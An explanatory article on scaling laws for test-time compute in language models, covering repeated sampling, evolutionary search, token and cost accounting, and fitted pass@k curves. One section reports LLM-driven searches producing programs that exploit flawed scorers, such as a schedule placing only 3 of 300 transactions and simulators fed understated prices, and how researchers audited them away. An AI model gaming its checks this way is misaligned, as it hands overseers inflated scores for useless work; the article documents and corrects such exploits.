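# Scaling laws for test-time compute: how the best score grows with repeated attempts and refinement

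## What a test-time scaling curve shows

A test-time scaling curve shows how much extra compute improves a model's best answer to a problem, by plotting the quality of the best answer so far against the compute used. Test-time compute is the computing a trained AI model does while it answers a question, as opposed to during training. With a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text, the simplest way to use more of it is to ask the same question ten times, or ten thousand, and keep the best answer. A user can also give the model its earlier answer and ask for a better one. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists repeated sampling, self-correction and tree search, which explores partial solutions as branches, among the main strategies for hard reasoning problems.

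The basic unit of test-time compute is the LLM call, which is one request to a model and the text it returns. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a call that involves more tokens costs more. A scorer, which can be a program, a suite of tests, or another model, grades each answer automatically. The number it returns is called the score, or fitness in work on evolutionary methods, and higher is better. Most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics because good scorers exist there, and nobody could grade a million answers by hand.

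### Ten attempts at one task

In an invented example, a model must write a program that loads a fixed list of parcels into a van. The score is the percentage of the van's volume that the parcels fill. A program that crashes or puts two parcels in the same place scores 0. Ten calls with the same prompt produce ten programs.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
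| Score | 61 | 58 | 70 | 66 | 0 | 70 | 74 | 63 | 69 | 73 |
| Running best | 61 | 61 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Running best, averaged over all orders | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 73.9 | 74.0 |

The running best is the highest score found so far. Here it rises at attempts 3 and 7 and stays flat everywhere else. Repeated sampling, or best-of-N, means drawing independent attempts from one prompt and keeping the best.

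Many tasks, such as proving a theorem, are scored only as pass or fail. The usual measure for these is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls the same quantity coverage. Suppose the van counts as properly loaded at 72% or more. Attempt 7 is then the first to pass, so this run solves the problem within ten attempts but not within five. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, pass@k is the running best after k attempts, averaged over the problems in a benchmark.

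### The curve V(N) and the gain per call

A single run is a staircase, and luck decides where the steps fall. If the 74% program had come out first, the running best would have been flat from the start. The useful object is therefore an average. V(N) is the expected running best after N calls, meaning the average over very many repetitions of the whole N-call procedure:

$$V(N) = E[\max(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_N)]$$

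where $s_i$ is the score of attempt i. The ten attempts at the van were independent, so any other order was equally likely, and the last row of the table averages the running best over every order. That gives a rough estimate of V(N) from one small set of attempts.

The gain per call, V(N+1) − V(N), is the expected rise in the best score from one more call. In the table, the second call adds 9.3 points, the third 1.6 and the tenth 0.1. Much of the second call's gain comes from protection against a crash. Without the program that scored 0, the gain would have been only 3.3 points. Crashes can be frequent in practice. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of 8,000 independent programs for a task of planning data broadcasts returned an error and no score.

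V(N) can never fall as N grows, because another call can only raise a run's best score or leave it unchanged, and V(N) is the average of those best scores. This guarantees that the answers themselves get no worse only if the scorer is perfect, meaning that a higher score always marks a better answer. In a scheduling task described by Oved and colleagues, the winning program scored five times the baseline by placing 3 of 300 transactions and ignoring the rest, so the recorded curve rose while the schedules became useless.

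The gain per call also shrinks under repeated sampling. Suppose the model can produce only the ten scores in the table on the van task, each equally likely on every call. When the best score so far is 61, seven of the ten outcomes would raise it, and the gain averaged over all ten outcomes is 5.8 points. At 70, only a 73 or a 74 would raise it, and the average gain is 0.7 points. At 74, no further gain is possible.

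The general argument has the same form. Write $M_N$ for the running best after N calls. Then

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = E[\max(s_{N+1} - M_N,\ 0)]$$

Each call draws independently from the same distribution of scores, while the best score so far, $M_N$, never falls. The average improvement from one more call therefore shrinks or stays level as $N$ grows. How fast it shrinks depends on the upper tail of the distribution. If a model very occasionally produces something excellent, a small average gain persists over many calls. On the five optimisation tasks that Oved and colleagues studied, the last doubling of the number of independent samples raised the best score by 0.00% on one task, by less than 0.5% on two, and by 1.37% and 3.63% on the others. Even the 3.63% gain was spread over thousands of calls.

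### Refinement and evolutionary search

Refinement means giving the model an earlier attempt, often with feedback such as its score or an error message, and asking for a better one. Evolutionary search is a form of refinement that stores earlier attempts and builds on them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a population of programs and selects some of the better ones. An LLM writes altered versions of them, a scorer runs and grades each new version, and the next round builds on the high scorers. In the van task, call 8 would start from the program that fills 74%.

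A proposal is one candidate that the search produces and scores, and it may take more than one LLM call. Oved and colleagues found that three search methods averaged between 1.3 and 1.8 calls per proposal, because of retries and the extra calls that some methods make to guide the search. A scaling curve plotted against proposals therefore differs from one plotted against calls.

With refinement, V(N) still cannot fall, because the running best is still a maximum. But the gains are no longer guaranteed to shrink, because the distribution of scores now changes with every round. A search can stall for fifty rounds, find a new loading strategy in the fifty-first, and then improve quickly as the model refines the new idea. In the comparison by Oved and colleagues, independent sampling had flattened by the end of the tested budget, while the evolutionary curves were still climbing.

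### How the field came to draw these curves

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of very large sample counts. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each programming-contest problem, discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted at most ten of the rest. The version with 41 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 16.9% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples per problem, 23.9% with 10,000, 28.2% with 100,000 and 31.8% with a million. The growth was roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in samples added a similar number of percentage points.

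FunSearch added selection by feeding high-scoring programs back into the prompt (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). Using about a million samples, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any previously known. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, used stronger models, edited whole files of code, and needed thousands of samples rather than millions (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). *AlphaEvolve* also plots score against the share of the compute budget used, and the full system did clearly better than a control that gave the model the same starting program every time.

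The first formulas for repeated sampling date from 2024. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics, coding and formal proof, and fitted a simple function to the growth of pass@k. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) and *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined how to allocate a fixed amount of test-time compute.

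### "Scaling law" and "compute-optimal"

Both terms come from the study of training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number that is high when a model predicts the next token badly. When the model's size suits the budget, the loss L follows a power law in training compute C:

$$L = (C_0/C)^{0.050}$$

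where $C_0$ is a fitted constant. Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by about 0.97, and the relation held over eight orders of magnitude. A scaling law, then, is a formula fitted to measurements that gives performance as a function of a resource. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

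Training compute is used once and changes the model, whereas test-time compute leaves the model unchanged and is needed again for every new problem. Training laws predict loss averaged over a large amount of text, while V(N) is specific to one model, one task (or set of tasks) and one search method, and changing any of them gives a new curve. The test-time curve has a firmer basis in one respect, because under repeated sampling with a perfect scorer it can be proved to rise with shrinking gains. The particular formula fitted to it is still empirical. Brown and colleagues report that their fits are less exact than training laws, and that a set of formal-proof problems departs most noticeably from the formula.

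"Compute-optimal" means making the best use of a compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that extra training compute should go mostly into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) revised that advice. It found that the best use of the budget that had trained the model Gopher was a model four times smaller, trained on four times as many tokens. Someone who measured only models built to the older recipe would have drawn a smooth curve and missed that a better one was possible.

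A test-time budget of 800 proposals could be split into four independent runs of 200 refinement steps or forty runs of 20. The number of runs is the width of the search, and the number of steps in each run is its depth. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compute the expected best score for every combination of width and depth that fits within a budget and keep the highest. These highest scores, taken across all budgets, form the compute-optimal frontier. A curve for one fixed recipe can touch the frontier or run below it, and the curve alone doesn't show which. *SETS* (2025), which studies a method in which a model checks and corrects its own answers, builds its curves in a similar way, by finding the best settings at each budget and drawing a line through the resulting points. Wu and colleagues choose the size of the model as well as the search strategy.

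### What users want from a curve

Readers most often use a test-time scaling curve to judge whether one more call is worth its price. That depends on the gain per call at the point the search has reached. In the AlphaCode results, the 41-billion-parameter model gained 7 percentage points between 1,000 and 10,000 samples per problem, or about 0.0008 of a point per extra sample. Between 100,000 and a million samples, it gained 3.6 points, or about 0.000004 of a point per extra sample, which is roughly 200 times less.

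The frontier is the relevant curve for a user deciding how to spend a fixed sum, a decision that often includes which model to use. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one problem with an expensive model and with a cheap one that cost about 15 times less per token read and 30 times less per token written. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it cost much less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so a plot of calls against score for the easy problem would have been a poor guide to how it would do on the harder one.

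To predict the score at a budget a thousand times larger, forecasters have to estimate the rate of growth from smaller budgets. The theoretical limit doesn't help, because, as Brown and colleagues point out, any model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing will eventually solve every problem. Yet none of the eight Pythia models they tested solved any of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. AlphaCode's first two scores, 16.9% and 23.9%, suggest a gain of 7 percentage points for every tenfold increase in samples. A straight line through them on a logarithmic scale predicts 37.9% at a million samples, but the measured score was 31.8%. Part of the shortfall may come from the limit of ten submissions per problem, since Li and colleagues saw the curve bend at high sample counts under that rule.

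## Recording the curve: what to count and how to average

The shape of a test-time scaling curve depends on what the horizontal axis measures. A curve that climbs steadily against the number of programs tried can look much flatter against tokens, because later attempts in a search usually use more tokens than earlier ones. Anyone who wants to fit a formula should therefore choose the unit before the search starts, while it is still possible to log everything.

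### Logging a search and replaying it

A usable record logs every LLM call and every candidate. The call log holds the tokens the model read, the tokens it wrote, and any reasoning tokens it used before answering. The candidate log holds each candidate's score and when it appeared. Oved and colleagues kept both logs on a shared clock for the 600 evolutionary runs in their token study. They could then count the tokens a run had used by the time a given program appeared by adding up every earlier call, including retries and calls that produced no program.

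An invented run on the van-loading task shows the bookkeeping.

| Call | What the call does | Tokens | Tokens so far | Score | Running best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a program | 5,000 | 5,000 | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | Edits it, and the result crashes | 9,000 | 14,000 | 0 | 61 |
| 3 | Suggests what to try next | 4,000 | 18,000 | none | 61 |
| 4 | Edits the first program again | 12,000 | 30,000 | 70 | 70 |
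| 5 | Edits the 70% program | 14,000 | 44,000 | 69 | 70 |

The run made four proposals in five calls and used 44,000 tokens. Its running best at 25,000 tokens is 61, because the program that scores 70 does not exist until call 4 finishes. A sloping line from 61 to 70 would show scores above 61 before the search had reached them.

Each point on the average curve is the mean, across all runs, of the best score each run has reached by that amount of compute. Runs rarely stop at the same point. If a run ended because the model declared itself finished, its best score should carry forward. Otherwise the average would cover only the runs that kept going, and the curve could jump or even fall just because the set of runs had changed. A run with no valid candidate yet also needs a score, such as zero or the score of the starting program, and that choice can determine the whole early part of the curve.

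Noisy scores also require measuring the winning candidates again. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that noise made its raw running-best curves overstate progress.

An average over a handful of runs is unreliable. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times under fixed settings. Repeated runs of a single pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107 on the task's score, while the mean scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. A team that compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each would have picked the weaker agent in 28% to 44% of cases.

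### Proposals and calls as units of cost

Most work on evolutionary search reports the number of proposals. Proposals are easy to count, but their prompts get longer as the search goes on, because each includes the program the model is editing and some earlier programs, and these programs grow. A fresh independent sample needs only the task description.

The choice between counting attempts and counting tokens matters most when comparing a search with independent sampling. Suppose that sampled scores follow a normal distribution and that one search proposal uses as many tokens as six samples. The expected best of 100 samples is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. But 100 proposals use enough tokens for 600 samples, whose expected best is about 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. A search that reached 2.9 with 100 proposals would therefore beat 100 samples but fall short of the expected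 best from sampling with the same number of tokens.

Counting calls instead of proposals fixes little of this. If the 100 proposals took 150 calls, sampling gets 150 attempts, and its expected best rises only to about 2.65. Like a count of proposals, a count of calls doesn't reflect the length of the prompt. In the logs of Oved and colleagues, the average call used between 12,400 and 28,100 tokens, depending on the combination of task and method. One call in an evolutionary search cost 3.3 to 4.4 times as much as one sampling call.

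### 600 logged runs, compared at equal tokens

The 600 runs came from Oved and colleagues at IBM Research, who tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, EvoX also evolves the rule that picks which programs to edit, and AdaEvolve is an adaptive variant. Each method made 40 independent runs of 200 steps on each task, with gpt-5-mini writing the programs.

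Two of the tasks are geometry problems, packing circles into a square and the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. The other three are PRISM, which schedules work on LLM servers; Cloudcast, which plans cheap data broadcasts; and ordering a batch of transactions. As a control, the researchers sampled 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone.

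OpenEvolve used 23,000 tokens per proposal on average, EvoX used 27,000 and AdaEvolve used 33,900. An independent sample used between 4,100 and 6,000, depending on the task. On one task, the most token-intensive method used 1.9 times as many tokens per proposal as the least intensive, so a comparison at equal numbers of proposals would have given it nearly twice the compute.

To compare evolution with sampling at a token budget B, the researchers split the budget evenly among k evolution runs and read each run's curve at B/k tokens. They computed the expected best score of the k runs and kept the k that gave the highest value. For sampling, they used as many samples as fit within B tokens. The table gives evolution's best score divided by sampling's, first at equal proposals and then at equal tokens.

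| Task | Cost of a proposal, in samples | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 1.31 → 1.27 | 1.33 → 1.28 | 1.32 → 1.23 |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02 → 0.99 | 1.05 → 1.05 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02 → 1.01 | 1.04 → 1.04 | 1.04 → 1.04 |
| Transactions | 7.2 | 1.03 → 1.02 | 1.04 → 1.04 | 1.03 → 1.02 |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

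At equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairs of task and method, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on Heilbronn. The lead on Cloudcast could be well above 5%, because the 95% confidence intervals for its ratios run as high as 1.19. A ratio also depends on where a task's scale begins, so a 4% lead may be small on one task and most of the possible improvement on another.

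According to the paper's abstract, the evolutionary advantage largely vanishes once token budgets match and the exploits are removed. Token matching accounts for the smaller part of that drop. In the table, which already excludes programs that cheated the scorer, matching tokens instead of proposals lowers the average ratio from 1.085 to 1.069, removing about a fifth of the margin. Matching calls lowers it only to 1.083. Independent sampling gained little from six times as many samples because it had already stopped improving on most of these tasks. On a task where it was still improving, the same correction could be much larger.

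The main limit of the study is the size of the sampling pool. The researchers chose not to extrapolate, so every comparison stops at the budget that the 8,000 samples cover, between 28 and 48 million tokens. The 40 evolutionary runs for a pair used 194 million tokens on average, so the comparison covers about a fifth of the evolutionary record and ends while the evolutionary curves are still rising. The researchers therefore call their margins lower bounds. A smaller bias favors the evolutionary side, because the researchers picked its best number of runs for each budget after seeing the results.

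Changing the model affected the results more than changing the unit did. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again won clearly on Heilbronn (by 17% to 26%) but by only 1% to 7% on circle packing. The researchers repeated the other tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Evolution led by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast, where it had shown almost no lead with gpt-5-mini, and the average ratio across these tasks was 1.31 at equal proposals and 1.30 at equal tokens. Each Gemini proposal used between 16,800 and 65,400 tokens. The number of tokens per proposal and the benefit of searching both have to be measured separately for each model.

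### Removing the scorer exploits

Before the audit, the largest advantage in the study was AdaEvolve's score on the transaction task, which was 5.06 times the best score from sampling. The schedule that earned this score, described earlier, left out nearly every transaction. In an earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues trace the flaw to a validity check that looked for repeated or misnumbered entries in a program's list of transactions, but not for missing ones.

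No choice of cost unit could have exposed this. The ratio was 5.06 at both equal proposals and equal tokens, because the search found the trick early and with few tokens. Oved and colleagues caught it by running programs again and checking what they had done. They went through each run in order, kept the best score that passed the check, and re-executed a program only if it would have beaten that score. This took about six re-executions per run instead of 200. After the audit, AdaEvolve's ratio on the task was 1.02. OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all of its winning programs placed every transaction.

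Only three of the 120 transaction runs had a cheating program as their best, but these exploits still determined the result because a single one can set the maximum. Evolution then produced more programs with the same exploit. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it.

Cloudcast had a subtler flaw. Its simulator calculated the price of a broadcast from network data that the program supplied, so a program could understate the prices and be charged a fraction of the true cost. Rerunning the program reproduced the false price, and only a comparison with the real network revealed it. Removing one such program lowered EvoX's ratio on that task from 1.08 to 1.05. On PRISM, 22 of 120 runs had a top program that served as few as 2% of requests, but the logs recorded the share served, so the researchers could filter those out without running anything. The two geometry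 tasks check their own output and showed no exploits.

A single extra number in the candidate log, the share of the job that the program completed, would have made all the re-execution unnecessary.

### Tokens and dollars

Token counts track compute far better than proposal counts do, but a token total combines tokens with very different prices. In the flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, a typical run read several million tokens and wrote a few tens of thousands. Providers charge more for written tokens than for read ones. Many also keep a prompt cache, which stores the part of a prompt the model has already processed and makes rereading it cheaper.

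Caching alone can reverse a cost ranking. On the same job with the same model, at list prices, the agent pi cost $0.08 a run and Anthropic's Claude Code cost $1.86. The provider served at least 97% of pi's input from the cache, but at most 11% of Claude Code's. At pi's cache share, Claude Code's tokens would have cost $0.20. Caching therefore accounted for most of the 23-fold gap, and the number of tokens for a factor of only about 2.5. With two other models, Claude Code cached normally. Cost can also vary between identical runs. A third agent, Hermes, cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 on three attempts at the same job.

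Token totals are also a bad guide to cost across models. When the same researchers replaced a small model with a larger one from the same family, the agents read roughly as many tokens, but the list price rose about fifteenfold.

Measuring in dollars puts all of this on one scale and can include costs that never appear in an LLM log. In METR's test, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and each could run experiments on 32 graphics processors. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a curve plotted against tokens would have left out most of the cost. METR recommends including every cost. Money is also the obvious common unit for comparing agents with human labour.

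Prices change, so Oved and colleagues report tokens. A log can support both token and cost reporting if it separates fresh input, cached input, output and reasoning tokens and also records experiment time. Anyone can then calculate the cost from a dated price list and recalculate it when the list changes. Grading costs also belong in the log when the scorer is an LLM.

### The expected best of k runs

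A researcher who has logged 40 runs can estimate the best score to expect from only five by averaging the best score in every possible set of five, much as the table of ten van attempts averaged over every order.

Sort the n logged results from lowest to highest, as $x_{(1)}, \ldots, x_{(n)}$. The expected best of k runs drawn from them is

$$\hat{V}_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} x_{(i)} \, \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

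The denominator $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of sets of k runs. For $x_{(i)}$ to be the best in a set, the other k − 1 members must come from the i − 1 results below it, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose them. The formula is exact, so drawing random subsets is unnecessary.

Suppose five van-loading runs end at 62, 66, 70, 71 and 78. There are ten ways to pick two of them. The 66 is the better of the two in one pair, the 70 in two, the 71 in three and the 78 in four, so

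$$\hat{V}_2 = \frac{66 \times 1 + 70 \times 2 + 71 \times 3 + 78 \times 4}{10} = 73.1$$

For three runs there are again ten sets. The 70 wins one of them, the 71 three and the 78 six, which gives 75.1.

| Number of runs, k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, exact formula | 69.4 | 73.1 | 75.1 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Expected best, drawing with replacement | 69.4 | 72.4 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 75.6 |

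The second row comes from an older formula that lets the same run appear more than once in a set. It weights $x_{(i)}$ by $(i/n)^k - ((i-1)/n)^k$. *Show Your Work* (2019) introduced it for a related problem, reporting how good a model becomes as researchers try more training settings. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) shows that its estimate is never higher than the exact formula's and that the gap is widest when k is close to n. The exact formula is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment.

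Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, simulated many batches of 30 results. The exact formula is unbiased, but its estimates varied most from batch to batch. The version with replacement had the smallest average squared error and led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two text classifiers was better, and they recommend it.

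That advice suits someone choosing between two models, but not someone fitting a growth curve, because the older formula always errs in the same direction. In the table, going from four runs to five adds 1.4 points by the exact formula and 0.7 by the older one. A curve fitted to the lower row would show a plateau that comes only from the small number of logged runs.

The exact formula becomes less reliable as k approaches n. The best of the n results has a weight of k/n, so at k = 20 out of 40 runs, a single run carries half the weight in the estimate. At k = n, the estimate is the best result. This is the case for sampling at the IBM study's largest budgets, where the budget covers the entire pool. When fitting a curve, it is better to stop well short of n or give the last points little weight.

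Failed runs need to be counted, because leaving them out makes each attempt look better and less compute-intensive than it is. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka computed the best of k attempts, they ranked runs that broke the task's rules below all the others, so a sample of k runs could contain no valid result. In the Haiku experiment of Oved and colleagues, only 1,612 of 8,000 Heilbronn samples gave a valid program. Each attempt used 3,076 tokens, so each valid program took about 15,300.

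### Runs with a token cap

Many agent benchmarks are pass or fail, and each run stops at a fixed number of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define a cumulative success curve for this case. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and they used the curve on seven benchmarks. For run i, let $s_i$ be 1 if the run ever succeeds and 0 otherwise, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The curve at t tokens is the average over N runs:

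$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ equals 1 if run $i$ succeeded within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise. On a task with partial credit, $s_i$ is the best score the run reaches.

Suppose five runs are each capped at 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 1, 4 and 9 million tokens. A fourth gives up at 3 million, and the fifth is still working when it reaches the cap. The success rate rises to 20%, 40% and then 60%, and the curve ends at 10 million tokens. With a cap of 20 million, the run that gave up would still have failed, but the run stopped by the cap might have succeeded. The success rate at 20 million tokens would therefore be either 60% or 80%.

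A log should record why each run stopped as well as whether it failed. A curve can go flat because of a limit on the number of turns, a time limit, or a rule that ends a run when the model keeps repeating its answer. McFadyen and colleagues used a repeated-answer rule, and it ended most of the unsolved runs on three benchmarks.

They judge whether a curve is still rising by its slope at the cap:

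$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{S(\text{cap}) - S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The slope at the end of the curve is the gain over the last doubling of tokens, rescaled to percentage points per tenfold increase. Growth is called weak if this slope is below 1 point. In the example, the last doubling adds 20 points, which gives a slope of 66, so the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

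A token cap also biases the sample of solved tasks, because it cuts off the longest ones first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. About 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks were solved only in runs that used 10 million tokens or more. No model finished a simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. In March 2026 AISI had reported that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in cybersecurity tests.

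METR notes that a lower cap is legitimate when every model passes nearly everything at a large budget, because it spreads the scores out enough to tell the models apart.

### One long run or a separate run at each budget

A researcher can get scores at 1 million, 2 million and 4 million tokens either by making one long run and reading its running best at each mark, or by making separate runs that each stop at their own budget. METR points out that the two methods are comparable only if what happens at each moment of a run depends on what came before, not on what the agent expects to happen later.

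An agent that knows it has 4 million tokens may use the first million to read code and test ideas, so its score at the 1-million mark will be poor. An agent that knew it had only 1 million would submit something sooner. Estimating small-budget performance from the long run therefore understates it and makes the curve look steeper than it should. METR recommends telling agents their budget, which makes each run more realistic but its intermediate scores a less realistic measure of performance on smaller budgets. It adds that nobody yet knows how large the effect is in practice.

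With independent sampling, the score part-way through a long run can stand in for the score of a shorter run, because no call depends on the others. The same is true of an evolutionary search if its rules don't depend on the total length of the run. A search that switches from exploring to refining near its final step needs separate runs for each length, or at least a few short runs to check the long ones against. The IBM comparison and AISI's analysis of how to split a budget both read long runs at earlier points, so both rely on the search rules not depending on run length.

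If the budgets double from 1 million to 128 million tokens, a separate run at each uses 255 million tokens in total, only about twice as many as the longest run alone. Separate runs also give independent points. Along a single run, a lucky find at 2 million tokens raises every later reading, so eight points from that run hold much less information than eight separate results. Standard errors that ignore this dependence are too small. Oved and colleagues avoided this by resampling whole runs 2,000 times and recomputing the comparison each time.

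## Fitting curves for tasks that are solved or failed

Curves for pass-or-fail tasks under repeated sampling are the easiest to explain, because a model's performance on one problem depends only on p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The attempts are independent, so the chance that all k fail is $(1-p)^k$, and pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. The chance that all attempts fail falls exponentially with k, since each extra attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. At p = 10%, it is 90% after one attempt, 35% after ten and 0.003% after a hundred.

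A benchmark contains many problems with different values of p, and its pass@k is the average over them. Suppose p is 19% for half the problems and 1% for the other half, so the average is still 10%. After ten attempts, the model has solved 88% of the easier half and 10% of the harder half, or 49% overall. If every problem had p = 10%, it would have solved 65%. After a hundred attempts, it has solved nearly all of the easier half but only 63% of the harder half, or 82% overall.

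Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for any number of attempts above one, a benchmark of mixed difficulty has a lower pass@k than a uniform benchmark with the same average p. Spreading the difficulties further apart without changing the average can only lower it more. Both results hold because $(1-p)^k$ is convex in p, so hard problems raise the average chance of failing all k attempts by more than easy problems reduce it.

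### How varied difficulty produces a power law

We now need a distribution for p, and the usual choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Its mean is a/(a+b), and a small a concentrates problems near p = 0.

Pick a problem at random from a Beta(a, b) benchmark. The first attempt fails with probability b/(a+b). A failure is evidence that the problem is hard, and after j failures in a row the success probabilities of the problems still unsolved follow a Beta(a, b+j) distribution. The next attempt therefore fails with probability (b+j)/(a+b+j). Multiplying these together gives the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts:

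$$1-\text{pass@}k = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j} = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(a+b+k)}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions and obeys Γ(x+1) = xΓ(x). For large k the last ratio approaches $k^{-a}$, so

$$1-\text{pass@}k \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a}$$

The unsolved share follows a power law in the number of attempts. Making ten times as many attempts always multiplies it by $10^{-a}$, so it forms a straight line with slope −a on a log-log plot. For each individual problem, the chance that it remains unsolved still falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

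The table compares a benchmark where p follows a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution across problems, with a mean of 10%, to one where every problem has p = 10%. Gains are in percentage points.

| Attempts so far | pass@k, every p = 10% | Gain from the next attempt | pass@k, Beta(0.5, 4.5) | Gain from the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.0 | 10% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.5 | 45% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 0.0003 | 80% | 0.096 |
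| 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 93.5% | 0.0032 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0 | 98% | 0.0001 |

Under the Beta distribution, the gain from one more attempt after k failures is the unsolved share multiplied by a/(a+b+k), the average p of the remaining problems. That average starts at 10% and falls to 3.3% after ten failures, 0.5% after a hundred and 0.005% after ten thousand. Each extra attempt adds less partly because fewer problems remain, but mainly because the remaining ones are harder.

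Bay and Yearick point out that each halving of the unsolved share takes a fixed number of further attempts under an exponential, whereas under a power law it multiplies the total number of attempts by a fixed factor, $2^{1/a}$. With a = 0.5 that factor is four, so going from 2% unsolved to 1% takes about 30,000 attempts per problem on top of the first 10,000.

The power law is less accurate when k is small. In this example, the formula gives 65% of tasks unsolved after ten attempts, while the exact figure is 55%. By a hundred attempts, the two are within half a percentage point of each other.

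### The hardest problems set the exponent

The exponent depends only on a. Like Beta(0.5, 4.5), a Beta(1, 9) benchmark has a mean p of 10%, but it has fewer very hard problems, and its unsolved share is exactly 9/(9+k). Its solved share is 92% after a hundred attempts and 99.9% after ten thousand. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) benchmark has a mean of 50%, but at large k its unsolved share shrinks at the same proportional rate as that of Beta(0.5, 4.5).

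Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that if the density of p behaves like $C\,p^{a-1}$ close to zero, then the unsolved share tends to $C\,\Gamma(a)\,k^{-a}$, whatever the distribution looks like elsewhere. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power-law curve implies a density of this shape near zero. Roughly, this is because the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. In the Beta(0.5, 4.5) example, 7.4% of problems have p below one in a thousand and 2.3% have p below one in ten thousand, close to the unsolved shares at 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

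If p has a minimum above zero across a benchmark's problems, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially rather than as a power law. This happens, for example, when p is spread evenly between 1% and 20%.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the same dependence in models trained by distillation. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, they trained small models to imitate a stronger teacher on text that the small models had written. They note that a small change in a problem's p changes its pass@K by $K(1-p)^{K-1}$ times as much. At K = 1,024, that factor is about 370 for a problem with p = 0.1% and 0.035 for one with p = 1%.

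An improvement on moderately hard problems can therefore raise pass@1 without raising pass@1024, while a slight loss on the hardest ones lowers pass@1024 substantially. One of their models gained 7.8 points of pass@1 on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and lost 16.7 points of pass@1024. The contest has only 30 problems, so that loss is five problems. But pass@1 rose and pass@K at large K fell in 10 of 16 combinations of teacher and mathematics benchmark, and in 12 of 16 with a second training set. This never happened in their coding or factual-question tests.

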